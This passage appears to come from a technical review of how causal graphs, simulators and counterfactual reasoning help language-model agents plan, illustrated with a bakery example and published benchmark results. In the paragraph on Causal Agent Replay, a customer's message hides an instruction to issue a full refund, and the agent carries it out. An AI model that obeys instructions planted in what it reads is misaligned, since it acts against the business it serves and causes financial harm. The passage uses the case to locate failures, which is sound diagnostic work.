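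The arrows limit how much the agent has to recompute. In Song and Cai's system, a predicted change in one service passes only to the services that an arrow links to it.

### Blocking and rescoring proposals

In many designs, the language model proposes actions and a program uses the graph to check them. Suppose the model proposes baking all thirty loaves on the first day. This requires three oven-hours, but the bakery has only two, so the program blocks the action and can return the reason to the model.

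An action can be possible and still ruin the plan. If the agent spends €15 on advertising first, it has €5 left for flour, which brings the stock to 10 kg, enough for 20 loaves. The order will then fail unless the first day's sales bring in at least another €5. A check of preconditions would allow the advertising, because the bakery has the €15 to pay for it. To catch the mistake, the program has to simulate what follows and give the action a lower score.

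The agent doesn't need to separate cause from correlation to plan the thirty loaves. The recipe and the size of the oven are known, and any correct list of preconditions and effects that handles amounts would produce the same plan. The difference would matter if the goal were to sell thirty extra loaves a week. Judging by the old manager's records, an advertisement sells 58 extra loaves, but its true effect is 10. So when an agent with a causal graph outperforms another agent, the improvement may come from knowing causes, or from search and validity checks that would work with any accurate model of actions. These two explanations are hard to separate in three published designs.

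### CausalPlan: rescoring with a learned matrix

*CausalPlan* rescores a language model's proposals in Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game. Two players fetch onions, put up to three in a pot, cook them, fill a dish with the soup and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The game has five kitchens, some of which force the players to depend on each other. The method works as follows:

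1. A player already trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) plays for 200,000 steps. The record describes each moment with yes-or-no features such as "holding an onion" and "the pot contains two onions".
2. Neural networks learn to predict the player's next action from these features and its previous action. Training also gives each possible arrow from a feature to an action a weight between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the arrow exists. A penalty discourages unnecessary arrows.
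3. The weights form a matrix. An action's causal score, p_c, is the sum of its weights for all the features that are currently true.
4. During a game, the language model proposes several actions, each with a probability p_a. The program calculates γ × p_a + (1 − γ) × p_c for each action, usually with γ = 0.5. It converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each value and divides by the total, and then draws an action at random.
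5. If none of the proposals is a legal action, the program picks the legal action with the highest causal score.

In the smallest kitchen, "put onion in pot" gets a weight of 0.6 if the player has just picked up an onion and 0.9 if the pot contains two onions, so its score is 1.5 when both are true. Having just picked up an onion also gives "place onion on counter" a weight of 0.5. Suppose the language model assigns 0.8 to the counter and 0.2 to the pot, and no other features matter. The combined values are 0.85 for the pot and 0.65 for the counter, which softmax turns into probabilities of 55% and 45%, so the matrix narrowly reverses the model's ranking. Even if the counter's causal score were zero, the program would still choose it 39% of the time, because the formula makes mistakes less likely but does not block them.

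Adding up weights also cannot express that an action requires two conditions at once. A player can fill a dish only when the soup is ready and the player is holding a dish, but finished soup alone adds 0.9 to the score for filling a dish.

*CausalPlan* tested four language models, each playing alongside five kinds of partner trained by reinforcement learning. The baseline was ProAgent, an existing language-model agent for this game, running on the same models. Averaging the published scores over the five kitchens gives these results:

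| Language model | Without CausalPlan | With CausalPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 75.7 | 88.5 |
| Llama-8B | 89.5 | 103.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 96.3 | 125.3 |
| Llama-70B | 128.3 | 150.7 |

Agents scored higher with CausalPlan than without it in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and kitchen, though each result comes from only three runs and some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. With partners that imitated human players, the Llama-70B agent scored about 30% higher with CausalPlan.

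The Llama-70B agent also beat all five reinforcement-learning methods in three of the five kitchens. Its largest lead came in a kitchen where one player has easier access to the ingredients. Playing in the second position there, it scored 266.7, while the best reinforcement-learning method scored 194.7. But the same language model scored 248.0 without the matrix, so most of that lead came from the model itself.

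A further test with Llama-8B in the smallest kitchen added the parts of the method one at a time. ProAgent, which uses a single prompt, scored 110.7. Splitting the prompt into an analysis and a decision raised the score to 121.3, adding the rescoring raised it to 141.3, and adding the fallback for illegal proposals raised it to 150.7. When the matrix came from records of Llama-8B's own play, the score was 125.3, barely above that of the split prompt, and it varied widely between runs.

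This pattern suggests that the matrix passes on the skill of whoever produced the records. A causal world model predicts what actions change, such as how many onions will be in the pot, but CausalPlan's arrows lead from the situation to the player's next action, so the matrix describes what a trained player tends to do. *CausalPlan* proves that enough data will identify the graph if the records include all relevant causes, but that graph shows the causes of the player's choices. A network that imitated the same player might help as much, and the experiments did not include one. The experiments are good evidence that it helps to combine a language model with an expert's habits and a fallback for illegal actions, but weak evidence that causal knowledge helps.

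### A learned simulator inside a tree search

*Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts the effects of actions. The model learns from images of the surroundings before and after an action, along with a text description of the action, such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light".

One neural network compresses each image into a list of numbers. Another rearranges the numbers so that different ones correspond to different causal variables, such as a car's position or the state of a light. The method can tell variables apart if actions affect each one in a distinctive pattern and the patterns change over time. A transition model then predicts the variables' next values. A component trained on a small set of labelled images matches the numbers to named variables, and a simple program describes the predicted state in a sentence,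 which the language model receives instead of a graph.

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Each round has four stages:

1. Starting from the present state, the planner follows branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a state it has not explored.
2. The causal simulator predicts the result of every valid action in that state.
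3. The language model, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, scores each action. The score combines how likely the model is to choose the action and how likely it is to call the action "good".
4. The planner follows the best-scoring action and repeats stages 2 and 3 until it reaches an end state or a depth limit. It then uses the scores along the way to update its estimates for the earlier choices.

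Gkountouras and colleagues tested the planner in two simulated environments. GridWorld is an eight-by-eight grid where cars move when their traffic lights are green. The agent can switch one of three lights or do nothing. iTHOR is a three-dimensional kitchen with objects such as a microwave, a toaster and an egg. The agent has 10 to 15 possible actions there. In the baseline, LLaMA 3 also predicted the next state, using a prompt that described the environment and included a few examples.

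The table shows how often each planner reached the goal and how often each world model predicted the correct final state when given a fixed sequence of actions. The number of steps is an upper limit on how many the task requires.

| Environment and steps | Goal reached, causal simulator | Goal reached, baseline | Final state correct, causal simulator | Final state correct, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
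| GridWorld, 2 | 95% | 20% | 92.2% | 22.0% |
| GridWorld, 4 | 73% | 11% | 82.9% | 8.5% |
| GridWorld, 6 | 46% | 8% | 79.7% | 4.5% |
| GridWorld, 8 | 42% | 6% | 75.8% | 0.5% |
| iTHOR, 2 | 58% | 25% | 68.0% | 28.5% |
| iTHOR, 4 | 44% | 11% | 63.0% | 11.0% |

The causal simulator did much better at every length. But over eight steps in GridWorld, its plans succeeded less than half the time, even though it predicted the final state correctly about three-quarters of the time. Many of the failures probably came from the search, which relied on a small language model to judge which actions looked good. GridWorld has 16 possible sequences of two actions but 65,536 of eight, so poor judgement matters more in longer tasks.

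The advantage is hard to attribute to causal structure. Gkountouras and colleagues trained the simulator on 10,000 runs of 100 steps each, while the baseline had only its prompt and prior knowledge. They did not test an ordinary transition model trained on the same data, which could also have learned the actions' effects correctly because the training actions were chosen at random from the valid ones. The experiment shows that a simulator trained on a particular environment is far more useful than a general language model guessing how that environment works, but it does not show whether causal structure helped the simulator learn.

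The structure probably made predictions worse for one action, picking up an object. The simulator predicted the result correctly only 43% of the time, compared with 69% for the language model. Gkountouras and colleagues think one reason is that the simulator treated an object's three coordinates as independent variables, although they change together when someone lifts the object.

### GATS: searching over preconditions and effects

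Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, describe a planner that can work without consulting a language model at all. It looks up each action in a STRIPS-style list of preconditions and effects. An action a that is possible in state s leads to the state

s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

where add(a) and del(a) are the facts that the action makes true and false. If an action has no entry in the list, the planner uses the effect that most often followed it in past records. If there are no useful records either, it asks a language model and stores the answer. In the main tests, every action had an entry.

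For each possible action, the planner predicts the next state and then runs a breadth-first search from there, which tries all one-step continuations, then all two-step continuations, and so on. If the shortest route to the goal takes d more steps, the action's value is 10 ÷ (d + 1). If there is no route, the state is a dead end and the value is 0. For the café's order, buying 10 kg of flour leaves two baking steps, so its value is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3. Spending €15 on advertising has a value of 0 if no sales bring in more cash. (GATS works with true-or-false facts, so amounts like these would need an extension or a separate fact for each quantity.)

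The planner can examine only a limited number of actions at each step, called its budget. To choose which to examine next, it uses a rule called UCB1, which selects the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × √(2 ln N(s) ÷ N(s, a))

Here Q is the action's average value so far, N(s, a) is how many times the planner has examined it, N(s) is the total for all actions in that state, and c sets how much to favour less-examined actions. The planner always examines untried actions first. It also keeps a graph of the states it has reached. If two sequences of actions lead to the same state, they share one entry, so the planner doesn't repeat the work.

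Williams and Nowicki compared GATS with two planners that use the language model Llama 3.2 and with a greedy planner. In ReAct, the model chooses each action in turn. In LATS, it proposes actions and evaluates states during a tree search. The greedy planner always takes the action to which the breadth-first search assigns the highest value. The 100 artificial tasks took from three to more than seven steps and included misleading branches and limited resources.

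| Planner | Budget | Tasks solved | Language-model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none | 64.0% | 13 |
| LATS | 5 | 70.7% | 17 |
| LATS | 10 | 92.0% | 37 |
| GATS | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| GATS | 5 | 84.0% | 0 |
| GATS | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Greedy planner | none | 100% | 0 |

GATS again solved every task in a second set of 120, while LATS solved 88.9% and ReAct 23.9%. LATS did worst on imitations of coding and web navigation and on long tasks with tempting shortcuts, solving 63.3% of each.

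The greedy planner's perfect score shows that the success comes from the breadth-first search, which finds the shortest route to the goal when the list of actions is correct. UCB1 only decides the order in which GATS examines the actions available at the current step. Once the budget is large enough to examine all of them, GATS makes the same choices as the greedy planner. With a budget of 1, GATS takes the first action it examines, which is why it solved nothing.

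GATS also had information that the methods it was compared with lacked. Williams and Nowicki acknowledge that GATS could look up the effects of actions, while LATS had to infer them. When they replaced the written effects with statistics from past records, GATS still solved every task. In these tasks an action's usual effect is also its true effect, so counting what followed each action is enough to learn its effect. The results therefore support exact search with an accurate action model, but provide little evidence about whether the model has to be causal in any stronger sense.

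There are two reasons for some caution about the size of the advantage. In the paper's example of a medium task, an agent that wastes its resource can fetch another, so the supposed dead end adds a few steps but doesn't prevent success. Also, the published command for reproducing the main results selects a "mock" backend, so it is unclear how closely the scores for LATS and ReAct reflect the performance of a real language model.

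### Putting the graph in the prompt or in a program

All three designs keep their graph or action model outside the language model and run it as a program. The simpler alternative is to write the graph into the prompt as text, for example "a loaf takes 0.5 kg of flour; the oven bakes 10 loaves an hour; flour costs €1 per kg".

When the graph is in the prompt, the language model has to do all the planning. It must pick out the relevant arrows, keep track of the flour and cash after each action, notice when two orders rely on the same stock, and remember all this when it chooses an action. Song and Cai found that in dialogues and stories, causal knowledge helped when it was presented in a form that made the relevant dependency usable at the time of the decision. By that standard, "You have two oven-hours today, so you can bake at most 20 loaves" is more useful than a list of every arrow in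 the bakery's graph.

Simulation in text is particularly prone to accumulating errors. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) found that GPT-4 predicted about 60% of single steps correctly in text-based environments, which would leave less than a 1% chance of ten correct steps in a row. It had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that happened without user action. Its successors are much better at arithmetic, but even rare errors add up over a long rollout, whereas a correct program makes no errors.

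A program also makes comparing many plans faster. A planner that considers M sequences of H actions needs M × H predictions. If each prediction requires a call to a large model, 50 sequences of eight actions take 400 calls before the agent acts. A program can apply the bakery's mechanisms 400 times almost instantly.

When the graph is in a program, the language model mainly translates. It has to turn "the café needs thirty loaves by tomorrow night" into a variable, an amount and a deadline, and name actions in a form the program recognises. This translation can go wrong. CausalPlan had to merge different spellings of the same action, such as "put_onion_in_pot" and "put_onion_In_Pot", and convert each description of the kitchen into the features in the matrix. Gkountouras and colleagues trained their simulator on varied wordings of each action, partly because the language model might describe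 an action differently from the training data. A mistranslated order can be hard to spot because the program will still produce an exact plan for it.

There are other ways to split the work. Xie and colleagues combined their two trained language models with separate procedures that check the preconditions against the current state and apply the effects. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes another option, in which the language model writes a program, for instance in Python, to serve as the world model. It writes the program once, before planning starts. A mistake in the program will affect every plan that relies on it, but people can read the program and test it.

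The main advantage of text is that the language model can consider things nobody put in the graph. Suppose the café's email mentions that a customer is allergic to sesame. If flour is the only ingredient in the graph, a program will approve thirty sesame loaves just as it would thirty plain ones. A language model that reads the email along with the graph may notice the problem.

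## How does a graph tell an agent what would have happened otherwise?

Suppose that in one ordinary week without advertising, customers asked the bakery for 45 loaves. The counterfactual question is how many they would have asked for in that same week with an advertisement. The mechanism for demand in ordinary weeks is

demand ← 40 + 10 × A + u

where A is 1 if the bakery advertises and 0 if it doesn't, and u is the effect of chance. A structural causal model gives the answer in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction:

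1. Infer the chance factors from what happened. Demand was 45 and A was 0, so u = 5. Perhaps a street fair brought in passers-by.
2. Change the action. Set A to 1 and leave everything else, including u, as it was.
3. Recompute. With an advertisement, customers would have asked for 40 + 10 + 5 = 55 loaves.

A forecast for a new ordinary week with an advertisement would be 50, because the agent doesn't yet know how chance events will affect the result. *World Models* stresses that the real and imagined runs must share an inferred background and differ only in the action. If the agent simulated the week twice with fresh chance events each time, the difference between the runs would reflect luck as well as the advertisement's effect.

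The first step can change how we judge a decision. Suppose the bakery had baked 50 loaves that week. It sold 45, and with an advertisement it would have sold all 50, so advertising would have added 5 sales. In an ordinary week with u = 0, it would have added 10.

Sometimes several values of u fit the records. The agent then has to weigh them by how probable they are, given what happened. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) states the general rule, which for a finite number of chance values becomes

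P(Y would have been y | evidence) = Σ P(u | evidence), summed over every u that gives Y = y under the new action

Suppose u is −5, 0 or 5 with equal probability. In an ordinary week without advertising, the bakery baked only 40 loaves and sold them all. Demand was therefore at least 40, so u was 0 or 5. If the bakery had baked 50 loaves, it would have sold 40 or 45, with equal probability. The checking program in *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) similarly lists every chance value that fits the observations, applies the intervention under each one, and accepts any resulting outcome as a valid answer.

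### Finding the decision that caused a failure

Suppose the agent chose the riskier plan for the café's 30 loaves, which left the flour purchase and two of the three hours of baking to the second day. The oven broke down for one of those two hours, and the café received 20 loaves. The agent infers the lost hour, keeps it in every alternative plan, and recomputes how many loaves each would have delivered.

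| Change to the plan | Loaves delivered |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Buy the flour on the first morning | 20 |
| Bake for two hours on the first day | 20 |
| Both | 30 |

Neither change would have helped alone. Without the early purchase, the bakery had flour for only ten loaves on the first day, and without the extra hour, the flour would have sat in the storeroom. The agent learns this from a single failure, without risking another order. If it had considered the safer plan and rejected it to hold on to its cash, it now knows that this cost ten loaves. Whether the choice was a bad bet is a separate question, which depends on how often the oven breaks down. (A failure may also show that the graph itself is wrong, but these calculations take the graph as given.)

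For a language-model agent, the "mechanism" behind each action is the language model, which may choose differently if run again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this variation to look for the step that caused a failure. In its example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision from the step before. The method looks for that decision by restoring the exact state before a step, having the same model choose again, and running the agent to the end. It repeats this many times, and if the failure rate drops, the step contributed to the failure.

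Choosing again at an early step also re-runs every later one, so an irrelevant first step can seem important because the later, decisive choice may come out differently. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. When several steps jointly cause the failure, a second method computes Shapley values, a measure from game theory. It adds the steps in many different orders and averages what each one contributes. In the table above, each change would get credit for 5 of the 10 missing loaves. Shah tested the method on a simulated run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about 0 to an irrelevant third step, for a total close to the exact value of 0.91.

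The usual alternative is to have a language model read the transcript and name the step that caused the failure. According to Shah, the best such method was right about 14% of the time on the benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), though the benchmark's own tests used models as old as GPT-4o. Shah validated the replay method only on small simulated systems. It also needs tools that can be re-run without real side effects, so it can't be used with tools that issue actual refunds.

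Shah's method also skips abduction. It estimates how often the run would fail if the agent resumed from a given point with fresh randomness. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) keeps the randomness fixed. In its system, a user gives a request to a language-model agent, which controls an environment and reports back. To find out what a different request would have led to, the system infers the chance events in the environment from the record. It then replays the episode with the new request, using the same events and the same random draws that determined the language model's wording.

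### Why a correct graph is not enough

Let U be a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1, X an action that the agent sets to 0 or 1, and Y the outcome. One possible mechanism is Y = U, so the action has no effect on Y. Another is Y = X xor U, which makes Y equal to 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1.

| Coin | Y = U, with X = 0 | Y = U, with X = 1 | Y = X xor U, with X = 0 | Y = X xor U, with X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
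| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column contains one 0 and one 1, so Y is 1 half the time whatever the agent does, and no number of experiments on X can distinguish the two mechanisms. But suppose the agent chose X = 0 and got Y = 1. The coin must have landed on 1 under either mechanism. If the agent had chosen X = 1 instead, Y would still have been 1 under the first mechanism but 0 under the second.

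Strictly speaking, the two mechanisms have different graphs, since only the second needs an arrow from X to Y. The problem remains when the graphs are identical. Suppose u is 5 or −5 with equal probability, and compare two mechanisms for demand in ordinary weeks:

- Chance adds u whether or not the bakery advertises.
- Chance adds u without an advertisement and subtracts it with one. This might happen if a street fair brings in passers-by but its crowds put off customers who come because of an advertisement.

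Under both mechanisms, demand is 35 or 45 without advertising and 45 or 55 with it, and the graph has the same arrows. If demand was 45 in a week without advertising, an advertisement would have raised it to 55 under the first mechanism and left it at 45 under the second. Both mechanisms produce the same probabilities, so even a learned transition model with perfect probabilities can't be used to tell which one is right.

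The difference between the two mechanisms matters when the agent judges a past decision, or when the chance factor carries over into next week. If the street fair continues next week, for example, an advertisement is worth 10 loaves under the first mechanism and nothing under the second. If the chance factor is instead drawn anew each week, the difference doesn't affect which action the agent should choose for next week, because advertising has the same range of outcomes under both mechanisms.

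Several further assumptions could determine the counterfactual. The agent might assume that chance adds the same amount under every action, which gives 55. Or it might assume that an unusually good week without advertising would also have been unusually good with it. Since 45 is the higher of the two values without advertising, the counterfactual is the higher of the two with it, again 55. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common assumption is that the action never changes the outcome from 1 to 0. This rules out the xor mechanism, where X = 1 does so in some cases.

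A weaker assumption may leave a range of possible answers. Suppose a randomised trial finds that the bakery sells out on 80% of days with advertising and 50% of days without. The share of days on which it would sell out with advertising but not without it could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. If advertising never stops the bakery from selling out, that share is exactly 30%.

The best remedy is to measure the hidden factor. If the agent records street fairs, it can test advertising separately in weeks with and without them. Counterfactuals about resources are often safer because the agent knows the mechanism. The recipe and oven size determine how many loaves another 5 kg of flour would have yielded, but no rule that definite determines how customers would have responded to an advertisement.

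### Counterfactual planning in Crafter

*Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents' Actions* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) builds "what if" comparisons into an agent that plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. The player sees a 9 × 7 window of a 64 × 64 map, gathers wood, coal and iron, makes tools and fights monsters. Many of the game's 22 achievements depend on earlier ones.

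The agent uses the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with two added parts. The first prompts the model to list the concepts and objects in the current scene, keep those relevant to the task, and draw a causal graph of them. For the task "defeat skeleton", the graph might include an arrow from the skeleton to the player's health. The agent adds this graph to its prompt before choosing an action.

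The second part compares the chosen action with three alternatives: doing nothing, doing the opposite (such as moving right instead of left), and taking a random valid action. A copy of the game runs each alternative from the current state. If r is the reward for the chosen action and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the alternatives, the score is

score = [σ(r − r₁) + σ(r − r₂) + σ(r − r₃)] ÷ 3, where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

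If the chosen action earns 1 and the alternatives earn 0, the score is 0.73. If the score is 0.5 or less, the language model receives the comparison and chooses again.

The formula compares only immediate rewards, although Fu and colleagues describe the score as measuring an action's causal influence on future states. The copied game also produces the next state for each alternative, but the method uses it to check that the transition is valid, not to calculate the score. If no action earns an immediate reward, the score is exactly 0.5, and the agent reconsiders even if its action was a necessary step towards a later reward. In the bakery, buying flour would score worse than doing nothing, because the bakery pays for the flour today but doesn't make the sales until tomorrow.

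The comparison is also closer to an intervention than to a three-step counterfactual, because the agent tries the alternatives before it acts and the method does not infer chance factors from a completed event.

The overall score is a kind of geometric mean of the 22 success rates, so it rewards breadth. An agent that always reached 11 of the achievements and never the other 11 would score about 9, while one that reached all 22 half the time would score 50.

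| Method | Type | Score after 1 million steps | Score after 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Planning | language model with graph and comparisons | 20.4 | 36.1 |
| Causal-aware LLMs | language model with causal knowledge | 18.9 | 33.6 |
| AdaRefiner | language model with adaptive feedback | 15.8 | 28.2 |
| Achievement Distillation | learning that uses the structure of the achievements | 21.8 | not given |
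| Curious Replay | reinforcement learning | 19.4 | not given |
| PPO (ResNet) | reinforcement learning | 15.6 | not given |
| DreamerV3 | reinforcement learning with a learned world model | 14.8 | not given |
| LSTM-SPCNN | reinforcement learning | 12.1 | not given |
| Rainbow | reinforcement learning | 4.3 | not given |

Human experts scored 50.5. SPRING, a language-model agent that needs no training steps in the game, scored 27.3. Counterfactual Planning scored highest of the three methods with results at 5 million steps, but at 1 million it scored below Achievement Distillation and well below SPRING. Its lead over Curious Replay was smaller than the variation between runs.

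At 1 million steps, removing the graph lowered the score from 20.4 to 16.4, and removing the comparisons lowered it to 17.8. With neither, the score was 15.6 (standard deviation 1.7). The graph seems to have contributed more than the comparisons, which on their own raised the score by less than one point. But Fu and colleagues did not report whether the graphs were correct, or test whether a plain list of relevant objects would have helped as much. The comparisons also relied on an exact copy of the game, which an agent running a real bakery would not have.

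### Personal causal graphs for dietary advice

Outside games, *Personalized Causal Graph Reasoning for LLMs* (Yang and Rahmani, 2025) uses causal graphs to recommend food. The resources are nutrients, and the outcome is how far and for how long blood glucose rises after eating. The data covered 34 people for about ten days each and combined glucose readings, activity measurements and records of the carbohydrate, protein, fat and fibre in their meals.

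For each person, a standard causal discovery method called the PC algorithm proposed arrows by testing which variables remain related once others are taken into account. Regression then estimated the strength of each arrow, on the assumption that all effects are linear. When a user asked how to avoid glucose spikes, GPT-4o identified the outcome in the graph, traced the arrows back to the nutrients that affect it, and ranked the paths by strength. It looked up foods rich in the helpful nutrients and checked each candidate with

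predicted change in glucose = Σ (influence of nutrient × personal response per unit × change in intake)

If the prediction was poor, the agent could look for another food.

To evaluate the advice, Yang and Rahmani built the agent's graph from the first half of each person's data and a reference graph from all of it. They used the reference graph to predict the response to 500 kcal of the recommended food, then subtracted the prediction from the person's usual response. Higher numbers mean a larger predicted reduction.

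| Method | After 30 minutes | After 1 hour | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal causal graph | 19.8 | 158.2 | 411.6 |
| ChatDiet, which retrieves facts from a causal graph in a fixed pattern | 33.9 | 120.5 | 307.1 |
| GPT-4o alone | 21.4 | 44.8 | −149.9 |

The personal graph did best over one and two hours. Removing the simulated check lowered the two-hour result from 411.6 to 402.7, while removing the ranking of paths lowered it to 367.0. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which nutrients mattered for that person.

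This is weak evidence that the advice would work, because nobody ate the recommended meals. The reference graph came from the same people, the same method and partly the same meals as the agent's graph, so an error shared by both graphs would count as a success. Half of ten days is only about fifteen main meals per person. Yang and Rahmani acknowledge that their graphs leave out sleep, stress, hormones and gut bacteria, any of which could influence both eating and glucose. GPT-4o alone had no comparable personal data, so we can't tell from its poor result whether causal structure helps more than personal data in another form.

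Yang and Rahmani's evaluation predicts the average effect of an intervention, although they call it counterfactual. Computing a counterfactual would require starting from one particular lunch, inferring how much a bad night's sleep had added to that day's glucose, and keeping that amount fixed while changing the food.

### How well language models answer without help

Two benchmarks test whether language models can answer formal causal questions on their own. CLadder, from 2023, covers association, intervention and counterfactuals. Each question starts from a causal graph of yes-or-no variables (*RE-IMAGINE*, 2025). A program calculates the answer, and templates turn the problem into a short story. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has 1,200 counterfactual questions about invented words such as "Ziklo". A typical question gives a chain of causes and asks whether the last event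 would occur without the first.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested recent OpenAI models on both. Guessing would score about 50%. The middle column shows CLadder's "deterministic counterfactuals", where fixed rules determine the outcome and chance plays no part.

| Model | CLadder, all questions | CLadder, deterministic counterfactuals | CounterBench |
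|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 72.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 79.1% |

For comparison, GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% on CLadder and the original GPT-4 scored 71.0%.

The random forest is a simple statistical classifier that uses only surface features, such as the length of the question, certain words and a few of the probabilities. It does well because CLadder's templates leave shortcuts. In many questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer. Clarke and colleagues also deleted the graph and background from the questions, and five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the questions lacked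 probabilities needed to calculate the answer. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from public copies of the data.

That explanation is less convincing for the deterministic counterfactuals. The random forest did no better than chance on them, while the reasoning models scored around 94%. The reasoning models may have learned subtler shortcuts, but the shortcuts available to the random forest cannot explain their scores.

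The CounterBench scores are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score rose from 52.8% to 89.4% when its prompt included worked examples and instructions to infer the background, apply the change, trace the consequences and check them. Newer reasoning models are unlikely to be worse at following a chain of causes than GPT-4o with a better prompt. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and the models may have misunderstood the meaning of "causes" in the benchmark. A pavement can be wet without rain even though rain causes wet pavements, but CounterBench's fixed rules may allow no other cause. Chen and colleagues' worked examples would have made this clear.

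Both benchmarks measure abduction poorly. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests reveal everything relevant, so a model can change the input and calculate the new result. Their own test uses short computer programs that each contain a hidden number, r. One program returns r − x if the input x is 15 or less. For a larger x, it returns x + r if r is below 5 and x × r otherwise. If the program returned −6 for an input of 10, then r was 4, and it would have returned 24 for an input of 20.

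When a program had several valid answers, the model had to find them all. OpenAI's o4-mini did so for 76% of simple programs but only 42% of those with three hidden numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 61% and 59%. Accuracy was 25 to 40% higher when the question included the hidden numbers. These models date from 2025, but open-ended questions were still difficult for stronger models a year later. On the benchmark in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), where models describe the long-term consequences of imagined changes, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1.

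A common error that Vashishtha and colleagues found was assuming an arbitrary value for the hidden number when working it out seemed too complicated. In the bakery, this would be like assuming that chance added nothing to the week's demand and answering 50 loaves instead of 55.

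## Where does the graph come from?

The earlier calculations took the bakery's graph as given. An agent can get a causal graph from a person or a tool's documentation, from the language model's general knowledge, from records of past behaviour, or from its own experiments.

| Source | What it supplies | How it goes wrong | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or documentation | Rules that somebody designed, often with exact amounts | It has gaps, and rules change | The manual states the oven's capacity, but one shelf has since broken |
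| The language model's general knowledge | Plausible arrows for familiar situations, almost for free | What is typical may not hold here | Advertising usually raises demand, but perhaps not in this street |
| Records of past behaviour | How strongly things go together in this particular place | Several graphs can fit the same records | Demand was higher in weeks with an advertisement |
| The agent's own experiments | What an action changes here | They cost time and money, and some variables are out of reach | The agent tosses a coin each week to decide whether to advertise |

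Documentation is the best source for anything people designed, such as recipes, prices and the inputs a piece of software needs, but it becomes unreliable when the rules change. Voyager, an early language-model agent for Minecraft, receives error messages that list missing ingredients, such as seven more iron ingots. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2025) changed the game's recipes but kept these messages, which may then have led Voyager to look for the wrong items.

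An agent can combine the sources. The bakery's agent could take the recipe from the baker, ask the language model what else might affect demand, and use the sales records to see which of those suggestions are worth pursuing. It could then save its experiments for arrows that are both doubtful and important, such as the one from advertising to demand.

### Several graphs can fit the same records

Suppose the bakery owns a pavement sign and records each day whether the sign was out, whether a queue formed, and whether the bread sold out. A queue formed on half of all days. The sign was out on 80% of days with a queue and 20% of days without one. The bread sold out on 90% of days with a queue and 30% of days without one, whether or not the sign was out.

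Two graphs explain these figures equally well:

- In the chain, sign → queue → selling out, the sign attracts customers, who form a queue and buy the bread.
- In the fork, sign ← queue → selling out, the staff put the sign out when they see a queue, and the queue also buys the bread.

Under both graphs, the bread sells out on 78% of days with the sign and 42% of days without it. In both, once we know whether there was a queue, knowing whether the sign was out doesn't help predict whether the bread sold out. The two graphs can produce the same probabilities for every combination of the three variables, so more records of the same kind can't show which graph is correct. Graphs that imply the same pattern of independence are called Markov equivalent.

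Records do rule out some graphs. If the sign and selling out were both causes of the queue, they would be unrelated overall, but the gap between 78% and 42% shows that they are related. A third equivalent graph, in which selling out causes the queue and the queue causes the sign, fits the percentages but not the order of events. A log of event times might also settle the choice between chain and fork, if it showed whether the sign or the queue came first.

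Otherwise the agent can intervene. Each morning it tosses a coin to decide whether to put the sign out, which removes any arrow from the queue to the sign.

| How often the bread sells out | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| The agent puts the sign out | 78% | 60% |
| The agent keeps the sign in | 42% | 60% |

One kind of intervention is enough, but it takes more than one morning because the bread sometimes sells out by chance. Forty days with the sign and forty without would identify the right graph about 95% of the time.

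### ADAM: proposing causes and testing them

ADAM, the agent that Yu and Lu built, combines a language model's proposals with experiments of this kind. It plays Minecraft, where players turn raw materials into tools that let them gather better materials. At first ADAM can only gather wood, and other actions become available as it finds new items. It sees letters in place of the actions' names, so it has to discover what each one does:

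1. ADAM starts several copies of the game with every item it has seen so far in its inventory. It takes the same action in each and records which items disappear and which appear.
2. A language model reads these records and proposes which items the action requires and which it yields.
3. ADAM starts again with only the proposed requirements. If the action never yields the expected item, the proposal lacks something, and the language model tries again. After repeated failures, ADAM collects new records.
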